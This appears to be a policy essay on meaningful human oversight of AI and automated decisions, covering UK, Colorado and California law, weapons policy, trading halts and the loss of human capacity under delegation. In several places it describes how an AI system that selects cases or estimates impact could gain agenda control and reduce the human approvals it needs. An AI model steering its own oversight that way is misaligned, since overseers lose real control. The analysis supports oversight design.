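Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data-protection regulation, classes a decision as solely automated if no person played a meaningful part in it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

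A decision that fails this test is usually still lawful, but Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, unless the person has explicitly consented or certain legal conditions apply. The Article 22C safeguards mostly operate after a machine has decided, whereas a participation threshold would block the decision until enough people agreed.

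The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. It requires organisations to consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under Article 22D, a minister can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A government could therefore use regulations to accept fairly limited review.

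The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would fall outside that definition even if an official had such an opportunity and never used it.

The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new articles in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a reviewer to know what the system's output is based on and have real power to question or reject it, so rubber-stamping is not enough. Many organisations probably don't meet this standard. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers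 between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Many of those employers had described their tools as supporting human decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a stricter regime, with a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, a passage quoted and summarised in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity,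 adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The government had two months to respond and made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

Colorado has gone further in saying who must prove that a review was real. Its law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, insurance or housing (Byte Back, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the state's Attorney General adopted rules under which a score, rank or recommendation about a person is presumed to have had that influence if the decision-maker looked at it before or during the decision. In an example from the rules, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews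 the candidates and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the manager's own review can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The rules let an employer offer evidence that the person deciding analysed substantial information besides the AI output, and had enough time, expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct their own review. An employer can also point to a decision that went against the output. In the August version in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the presumption arose only when the decision matched the output. That version also listed, as a point to consider, whether the decision-maker had looked at the primary evidence or only at the AI output. A judgment that the manager records before seeing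 the AI's answer would be stronger evidence of independence than a later account of the manager's thinking.

Businesses objected that the presumption is too broad. Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow it in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, preferred the test in California's privacy regulations, which apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The objection has some merit, since a manager may glance at a score and ignore it. But only the employer has the records, so an applicant could rarely prove that a manager had followed the score.

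The presumption has modest consequences in Colorado, because it settles whether the law covers a tool and does not by itself make a decision illegal. If the law covers a tool, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review, which must be done without AI assistance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

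Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

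| | UK data-protection law | Colorado | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Relying primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss |
| How the law treats the reviewer | Leaves "meaningful" to guidance and regulations | Presumes that a score the reviewer saw had influence | Requires support from other information |
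| Effect if the reviewer adds nothing | Safeguards for the person affected | Notice and a human review on request | The employer may not use the output |

Only California's law gives the reviewer something like a veto. But the reviewer starts from the machine's conclusion and looks for support, which makes finding it more likely. A personnel file may consist largely of earlier scores from the same system. A right to override can mean little by itself, as Amazon's experience shows. In 2018 the company's lawyer wrote that its system generated dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors", while Amazon maintained that supervisors could override it. At one Baltimore warehouse, about 300 full-time workers out of a staff of about 2,500 lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Under SB 947 workers cannot sue, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation, so a careless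 review might cost a large employer less than a careful one.

### Whose vote should count

The laws point to several conditions that a charter could set before a person's vote counts towards the human minimum.

The person needs information that does not come from the AI system. A director voting on a power station should read the engineers' report as well as the system's summary of it, or speak to somebody who has inspected the plant. Summaries from the same model are not independent of each other. The best evidence for this condition comes from the Allegheny County call workers, who had heard something the score did not include.

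Directors need both time and competence to judge a proposal. An expert cannot properly assess a three-hundred-page file in two minutes, and extra hours will not help someone who doesn't understand the subject. A practical test is to ask each director, before they see the system's recommendation, what facts would make them vote against the proposal, and to treat anyone who cannot name any as not ready to vote.

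Authority means that a person can refuse without needing permission or being punished. A company secretary who must sign whatever the board passes has none. A person can also have less authority in practice than the formal rules give them. If a director can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a two-page justification to reject it, the organisation is discouraging disagreement. Requiring a short written reason for either choice would remove that bias.

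These conditions resemble four listed by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta: relevant information, functional understanding, a real possibility of contradiction and effective power to intervene (Legal Theory Blog, *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened, as evidence of control, not part of it.

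A record of disagreement also belongs with the evidence. If a charter refused to count directors who had never overridden the system, a director might reject one harmless proposal a month to stay eligible, while a careful director working with an excellent system might lose their vote. The record is more useful for judging the whole arrangement than for judging individual directors. A board that has rejected no AI recommendations in three years should plant errors in some new ones to find out why.

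The conditions need to apply only to votes in favour. A motion fails when it lacks enough qualified supporters, so a director who refuses to support it because there was no time to read the file is already doing what the rule intends. If a board of five people needs three human votes and two members have read only the system's summary, the other three must all vote in favour, and any one of them can block the motion until their colleagues have read the file.

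Whoever decides which directors qualify could abuse that power. A chair who wants a motion to pass could give its supporters a quick briefing and then certify them. The charter should specify the documents and the minimum reading time in advance, and somebody outside the board should check them. Whoever wants to rely on the vote should bear the burden of proof, as with smaller cockpit and control-room crews. Colorado's rules already place this burden on employers.

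### Whether oversight rules make things worse

The legal scholar Ben Green has argued that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when organisations follow them. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded, as Crick summarises it, that the policies often assume people can do things that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that they may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An agency that might have had to abandon a bad algorithm can keep it by adding a reviewer, and can blame the reviewer for any error they miss.

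According to SmarterArticles, Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automated except for people who rubber-stamp the results. Laws against purely automated decisions do not cover such a process. Madeleine Clare Elish called the human in a highly automated system a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

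Requiring a minimum level of human participation can make a decision look more legitimate without making it better. For example, a ministry could defend an AI-designed benefits policy by pointing out that three officials had voted for it, even if none of them understood it.

One reply is that Green's evidence is about catching errors, and people can serve other purposes. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues distinguished several in 2023, including justifying a decision, being accountable for it and slowing it down. For example, a parliament's consent to war matters because its members answer to the people who would fight, even if an AI system predicts wars better than they do. This reply works for the legitimacy argument, but members still need to know what they are consenting to, because otherwise they cannot explain it to voters.

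Another reply is that oversight sometimes works, as it did in Allegheny County, so a rule could require evidence that it works in the case at hand. Green similarly proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show that its form of human oversight is effective, and the public could then review and approve the plan. This would strengthen a threshold, because an agency could no longer present its reviewers as a safeguard if they failed a test with planted errors. But it also requires a body that can refuse the agency, and many countries lack one for AI. The UK is among them, as the human rights committee's call for a new regulator shows.

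*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. There is a good case for this in banking. Nobody can seriously examine every card payment that a fraud detector blocks, and a clerk who appears to do so may give others false reassurance. A named executive who could lose their job over the system's failures has a reason to test it properly, limit what it can decide and switch it off when it malfunctions.

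Accountability works best when there are many decisions and each is small enough to correct. The bank can refund a customer, adjust the system, and judge the executive by next month's figures. Accountability works badly for a single decision that nobody can undo, because dismissing an executive afterwards does not reverse the sale of a power company or recall a missile. Such decisions are few, so they are also the ones where a human vote is most practical.

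An accountable executive also needs the power to refuse to use a system. The executive cannot control a system if the board has ordered the bank to use it, the supplier will not explain it, and the staff who could do the work by hand have left. An executive who is still held responsible for it is in Elish's crumple zone too. Regulators could guard against this by requiring the executive to show that the bank can run for a specified period without the system.

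## The cost in speed

Requiring a human vote adds little expense or delay when decisions are few and can wait. But a payments office may make thousands of decisions a day, and a warship may have less than two minutes to stop a missile. In such cases, requiring a minimum number of humans adds expense or delay, and whoever bears it has a reason to shorten the review.

### How many reviewers a minimum needs

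An organisation can estimate the number of reviewers it needs on duty with this formula:

reviewers = people per decision × decisions per hour × hours per review ÷ share of working time spent reviewing

Suppose the invented fund's system makes 1,200 payments an hour, two people must approve each one, and each review takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. If reviewers spend 80% of their time reviewing, the fund needs 2 × 1,200 × 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 150 people on duty at any time. Round-the-clock cover would take about 714 employees, because someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers 1,840 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

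| Time per review | One person per payment | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 minute | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 minutes | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| 10 minutes | 250 | 500 | 750 |

Cutting each review from three minutes to 20 seconds eliminates 133 of the 150 posts, and every payment still has two approvals on record. Cutting from two reviewers to one eliminates only 75 posts, and any auditor can see it. A manager under pressure will therefore probably shorten the reviews first.

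Some human reviews seem to last only seconds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that software had marked for rejection. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target that an AI system called Lavender proposed, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine every target independently.

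Some of the 20% of time that reviewers don't spend reviewing is useful because it shortens the wait for review. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, and a lone reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average case waits 12 minutes before its three-minute review. If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 57 minutes. A pool of 150 reviewers avoids most of this waiting because one of them is nearly always free.

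The fund could instead review fewer payments, but review them properly. If two people spent three minutes each on only 5% of the payments, eight reviewers would be enough. But if the AI system chooses the 5%, it decides which payments people see. Also reviewing a random sample of the other payments would show whether the system is leaving out ones that people would have stopped.

Another option is to require more people when the stakes are higher. In *Programmable Participatory Governance*, Montenegro (2026) proposes this for citizens' votes, with a required turnout equal to a base level plus an amount proportional to the proposal's estimated impact. In Montenegro's simulations, higher thresholds increased participation but reduced the number of decisions that got through, and the variable threshold was meant to balance the two. These are stylised models of civic voting, so they are weak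 evidence of how fast a board or a control room would work. The idea still carries over easily, and a company could require one approval for a routine payment and five for the sale of a power company. The weak point is the impact estimate, because if the AI system makes it, a low estimate reduces the number of people whose agreement the system needs.

### Waiting for several people

Even a single decision can be slow if the people who must agree are asleep, travelling or in another meeting. Suppose everyone agrees, and each person responds independently after ten minutes on average, sometimes much sooner and sometimes much later (an exponential distribution).

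| Approval needed from | Average wait | Chance of approval within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10 minutes | 63% |
| Two named people | 15 minutes | 40% |
| Three named people | 18 minutes | 25% |
| All of five people | 23 minutes | 10% |
| Any two of five people | 4.5 minutes | 94% |
| Any three of five people | 8 minutes | 74% |

Getting approval from any three of five people is faster than getting it from one particular person. A minimum therefore does not have to be slow if enough people are qualified to meet it. Most of the delay comes from requiring specific individuals or unanimity. When the pool is large, as with the shop guards, a refusal needs to count against the proposal.

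The figures are too optimistic for emergencies. A power cut that requires an urgent decision may also take down the phones, and at three in the morning all five people may be asleep. An organisation that depends on quick approval has to pay people to be on call, and should test how long it takes to reach them.

### Four designs

An organisation can put people at four different points in a fast process.

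| Design | Decisions it suits | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| People approve each act | Few, serious, and able to wait | Nothing happens |
| People supervise and can veto | Frequent, and easy to stop or undo | The act goes ahead |
| People approve a limited class of acts in advance | Very fast, but foreseeable | The system acts within the limits and stops outside them |
| A rule slows the process itself | Those where everyone can pause together | The pause ends, or continues until people lift it |

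Approval of each act is the only design that requires a person to agree to every act at the time, so it is poorly suited to a failing power grid.

Supervision, where silence counts as consent, works better if the system announces each action and waits before taking it. With the response times above and a ten-minute notice period, the chance that at least one of five supervisors responds is over 99%. But that supervisor also has to find the problem and be willing to object, and each of the five may assume that another has looked.

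Advance approval saves the most time. At 1,200 payments an hour, the fund makes 864,000 payments in a 30-day month, and having two people each spend three minutes on every payment would take 86,400 hours of work. If five directors instead spent two full days setting the rules for that month's payments, the work would take 80 hours. All five could vote, so the required minimum of human participation could be high without delaying any payment.

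The protection then depends on how narrowly the directors define the class. "Payments to suppliers" is too broad. A better rule would list the approved suppliers, cap each payment and the day's total, and expire after a month. The daily cap is needed because thousands of individually harmless payments can together empty the account. If the approval instead lasted until somebody objected, the arrangement would gradually become supervision with a veto.

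### Missile defence

Missile defence leaves less time for a human vote than almost anything else. Israel's Home Front Command gives people in Sderot, a town near Gaza, 15 seconds to reach shelter after a rocket alarm. At sea, the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At three times that speed it takes 31 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile.

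Some ships and air-defence batteries can therefore fire automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. People decide whether to turn the mode on, and they choose the area and the kinds of target. This is advance approval, with supervision for whatever time is left.

Human supervision can add little when people lack the time and information to check a system's judgment. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the US crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had the authority to refuse, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had only a voice radio link to headquarters and little independent information about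 what else was in the sky.

Even a very accurate system makes mistakes like this when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in that campaign and nine missile attacks that Patriot engaged. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such mistakes alongside nine correct identifications. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

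More time and more human control do not always help. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the crew expected an air attack.

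These two cases suggest requiring the minimum human participation earlier, before an attack begins. Several officers could take an hour to decide that a battery may fire automatically at objects on a ballistic path but must wait for approval before firing at anything that might be an aircraft. This limit carries a risk, because a cruise missile can look like an aircraft on radar and the battery would then wait to fire at it. Officers can weigh that risk far better in advance than a crew can in one minute.

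### Trading halts

Stock exchanges, unlike a ship's crew, can gain time by pausing activity for everyone. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading on all US stock exchanges normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020. Trading in an individual share stops for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds.

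Trading halts can work even when they are too short for people to decide anything. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a widely traded contract on the S&P 500 fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading in it for five seconds. According to the two US market regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices soon began to recover.

A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the second one stopped them from selling. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

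US trading halts also end automatically, so people get time to think but do not have to agree to anything. An exchange could turn a halt into a participation threshold by requiring, say, three of five officials to approve the restart. That would make sense if trading had stopped because of a software fault that could recur. After an ordinary fall in prices, it would hurt investors who need cash, because they could not sell until the officials agreed.

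Supervision can fail without an automatic limit, even when staff are watching. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update at the US trading firm Knight Capital began sending unwanted orders when the market opened. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that the system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the opening, but nobody acted on them. In about 45 minutes the firm sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost over $460 million. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. A cap on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading much earlier, without anyone having to understand the fault first.

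### American rules for weapons

US military policy relies mainly on advance approval. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this requirement does not mean a person must control the weapon by hand. They cite an example from Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

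The directive sets a minimum number of people for approving a new type of autonomous weapon, but not for firing one. Three senior officials must approve the system before formal development, and three must do so again before the military uses it. Two officials take part both times, so approval requires four in all. If there is an urgent military need, any of them can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review, which reduces the number from four to two. Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days of issuing it, which is too late for Congress to prevent it.

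The directive's wording dates from January 2023 and may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), would turn much of this policy into law and tighten it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill covers weapons that use AI to propose, prioritise or attack targets. A designated commander would be accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements" and would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", however much the AI had contributed.

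The phrase "class of engagements" matters because a commander has time to review only a limited number of attacks individually. A commander who spent three minutes on each attack and 80% of the time on reviews could approve only 16 an hour. A faster pace would require approving a class of engagements in advance. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the fighting. That makes it clear whom to blame, but the general may know less about a particular target than a captain nearby.

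The bill would therefore limit a commander's approval to an attack completed within a set time and area and against a set group of potential targets. A weapon that could not stay within those limits would have to stop until people had reassessed the situation. It could not widen the limits itself, and the designated commander would have to review any attack on targets that nobody had authorised. The fund's directors would need the same kinds of limits for payments.

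Under a separate rule, weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms that lose contact with their operators may still attack a target that an operator has already selected, but may not choose a new one. This default is cautious, but it lets an enemy stop a drone from choosing new targets by jamming its radio link.

Under the bill, new weapons would need the joint approval of three officials before development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military could use a weapon, there would be a second review, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. "Jointly verify" presumably means each of the three has a veto. This is the strictest form of human participation threshold, and it doesn't slow decisions on the battlefield. The bill has no equivalent of the directive's waiver.

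It has wide exceptions. Most of its requirements, including the one for an accountable commander, would not apply to systems used only against incoming munitions, provided that there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt. Patriot would probably not qualify for the exemption, since crews also use it against aircraft. The same clause lists "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the wording exempts the drones themselves under those conditions.

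Two other exceptions, which have less to do with speed at the moment of firing, would exempt cyberspace capabilities and systems whose only purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets from most of the bill. An AI system could then choose which targets the commander sees without meeting the bill's rules on design, review and records. This would give the system agenda control when the commander may have seconds to consider the options. The bill also makes it optional to test whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject the system's recommendations. That test would be more likely to reveal 20-second reviews than most of the bill's other provisions.

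### The 2027 defence act

The defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year, has a better chance of becoming law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions for 2027 that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, was still a bill on 8 December 2026. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The final act could therefore still change or drop the AI rules in the earlier drafts.

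The Senate committee's draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons rather than Schiff's. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether officials could still use it.

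The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a less detailed section that would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The update would include procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Neither draft, as these summaries describe it, sets a minimum number of people for an attack.

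### People in a nuclear decision

Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, which is already law, declares that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the measure keeps final authorisation firmly under human control while allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. That description is stronger than the section's wording. The section is a statement of policy, and it concerns the people who carry out an order, not the president's decision to give one.

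The Senate committee's 2027 draft goes further by banning AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to select nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

The HALO Act has the widest wording of the three. Under it, the Pentagon could not use AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, including those on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" covers the officers who interpret a warning before it reaches the president. Their role matters because a president who decides alone, within minutes, because of a false warning would still meet any requirement that a human make the decision. More people in the warning system would make the president more likely to learn that the warning is false.

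### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the administration calls "SI" (super intelligence). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in one sentence: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, and SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he again spoke only of major operations.

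A requirement for human involvement in "any military decisions" would cover a ship's automatic gun firing at a missile, and might rule that gun out if involvement means approving each shot. A requirement limited to "major military actions" would probably not cover the gun, but each government could decide what counts as major. A thousand small drone strikes might never count as major, even if together they amounted to an offensive.

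"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who switches on a system is involved in everything it does afterwards, and so is one who must pass on its orders. Neither version specifies how many people must be involved or requires that anyone be free to refuse.

No published text settles these questions. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that is a broader and vaguer aim. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

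In an earlier, narrower but clearer agreement, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that wording after the meeting. Trump and Xi could still produce something similar. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and a written rule would fit naturally in that plan.

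### If a rival does without people

The main strategic objection to a human minimum is that it binds only the side that adopts it. Human approval takes time, and in some contests the faster side wins. A country that requires approval could then lose to one that doesn't, and the rule would protect nobody. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that adopt oversight rules unilaterally to face the same competitive pressure. Basumallik and colleagues report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "speed wins" in his AI strategy memo of January 2026 and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

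The objection about speed is strong when people must approve each act in a fight that lasts seconds, but much weaker when they approve the rules in advance, because they vote before the fight. A navy that needs five officers to approve the rules for its automatic guns can fire as fast as a navy that needs one. It loses time only when events fall outside the rules, and an opponent who learns their limits may try to exploit them.

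Countries can also limit speed together, as stock exchanges do when they all halt trading at once. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these could reach their targets in about ten minutes, so removing them gave leaders on both sides more time to judge a warning. Inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed, but a minimum level of human participation is harder to verify, because the same drone can fly with or without a person's approval and a software update can remove the requirement overnight. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

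A less ambitious step is to agree on what to do when something goes wrong. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an automated system attacks by mistake, a call could give the other side a reason to wait before retaliating. Whether the two countries will agree to anything stronger is uncertain. On the day their presidents met in Shenzhen, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

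A country may also have reasons to keep a human minimum even if its rival refuses to. Speed is an advantage only when the fast decision is right. Patriot's crew fired in time and killed two allies, and Knight's software traded faster than anyone could stop it. Two fast systems can drive each other to results that neither owner wants. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched two Amazon sellers' pricing programs raise the price of a textbook on flies to more than $23 million. One program set its price at 1.27 times the second's, and the second undercut the first by less than 1%, so the price rose by about 27% each round. A price cap in either program would have stopped the rise. Two automated forces that each answered an attack with a slightly stronger one could escalate in the same way, and a limit on one side alone might interrupt the escalation.

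Many deadlines are also chosen. A land-based nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after detection and briefing, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. That limit exists because the United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. A president willing to rely on them would have time to consult several people and wait for proof that the attack was real. Waiting would risk losing the missiles in the silos, and some strategists consider that risk too high.

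Financial markets offer a civilian example. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price differences between two investments that track the S&P 500. In 2005 a typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 competition had cut this to 7, but the profit from each difference had hardly changed. Traders had paid for ever faster equipment mainly to beat one another. The economists proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, for instance ten times a second, so that being slightly faster would no longer be profitable. A tenth of a second is still far too short for a human vote, but the proposal shows that whoever runs a market can decide how much advantage speed gives.

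No charter can extend the time people have to respond to an incoming missile, but a ministry that gives its officials 20 seconds to review a benefits decision has chosen that deadline itself. It could hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or let applicants wait another day. The ministry should have to explain why it did none of these before it claims that human agreement is too slow.

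## How to judge whether human decision-making could be restored

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to benchmark their reversibility capacity, which requires a testable definition. An office has reversibility capacity for a task if its people could take the task over and do it to an acceptable standard before the disruption causes unacceptable harm. This capacity can differ from one task to the next. A ministry might be able to take back building permits in a week but need several years to take back tax audits.

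### Low influence and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines two quantities that need to be kept separate when judging whether human decision-making could be restored. *H* is how much effective influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people avoid permanently losing their influence, given a specified process such as steady delegation to AI. Both concern humanity as a whole, but the same distinction applies to a single office. If an AI system decides every benefit claim during a holiday week while trained officials are at home, human influence is close to zero, but it returns when the officials come back to work. In another office, three officials in their sixties still decide every claim and nobody is learning the work from them, so human influence is high but unlikely to last.

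Counting human votes or overrides measures only the influence humans have now. No test can measure permanence directly, because an office that has failed to recover for ten years might still recover in the eleventh. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends reporting only that the office failed to recover by a stated date. To call the loss irreversible, an assessor must also explain why there is no realistic way left to restore human decision-making.

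In the RAND interview, Boudreaux named three obstacles that could prevent the restoration of human decision-making: AI systems that keep power, lost skills and the cost of removing the systems. An assessor can check whether the systems would keep power by reading the charter and finding out who controls the servers, and can check for lost skills by testing people. Cost is harder to judge, because a government that is unwilling to pay today may pay after a disaster.

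### Sahoo's reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a *reversibility threshold* beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Cost is central to this threshold. People could still learn the work, but rebuilding would require so much spending for so long that an institution comparing it with using capable AI would rationally decline.

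In Sahoo's model, human capacity shrinks each year by the fraction δ*D* + α, where *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, δ is the erosion that delegation causes, and α is a further loss when capacity goes unused. The baseline sets δ at 8% and α at 9%, so an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It has 6% of its original capacity left after 15 years and 2% after 20. The baseline simulation crosses the threshold between 15 and 20 years. With rates of 3% and 2%, it crosses after 40 to 50 years, and with 15% for both, after 8 to 12.

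Sahoo considers the existence of a threshold robust because it appears under all three sets of rates. But the equation has no term for recruitment or training, so capacity can never rise. If delegation continues, capacity will eventually fall below any level chosen as the threshold, and Sahoo does not specify that level. The historical evidence is also weak. US federal spending on prevention reportedly fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 and never regained its earlier level, but this could be because Congress had other priorities, not because agencies were unable to rebuild. Sahoo also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, although the paper's own figure of $150 billion was nearer 5% of that year's budget.

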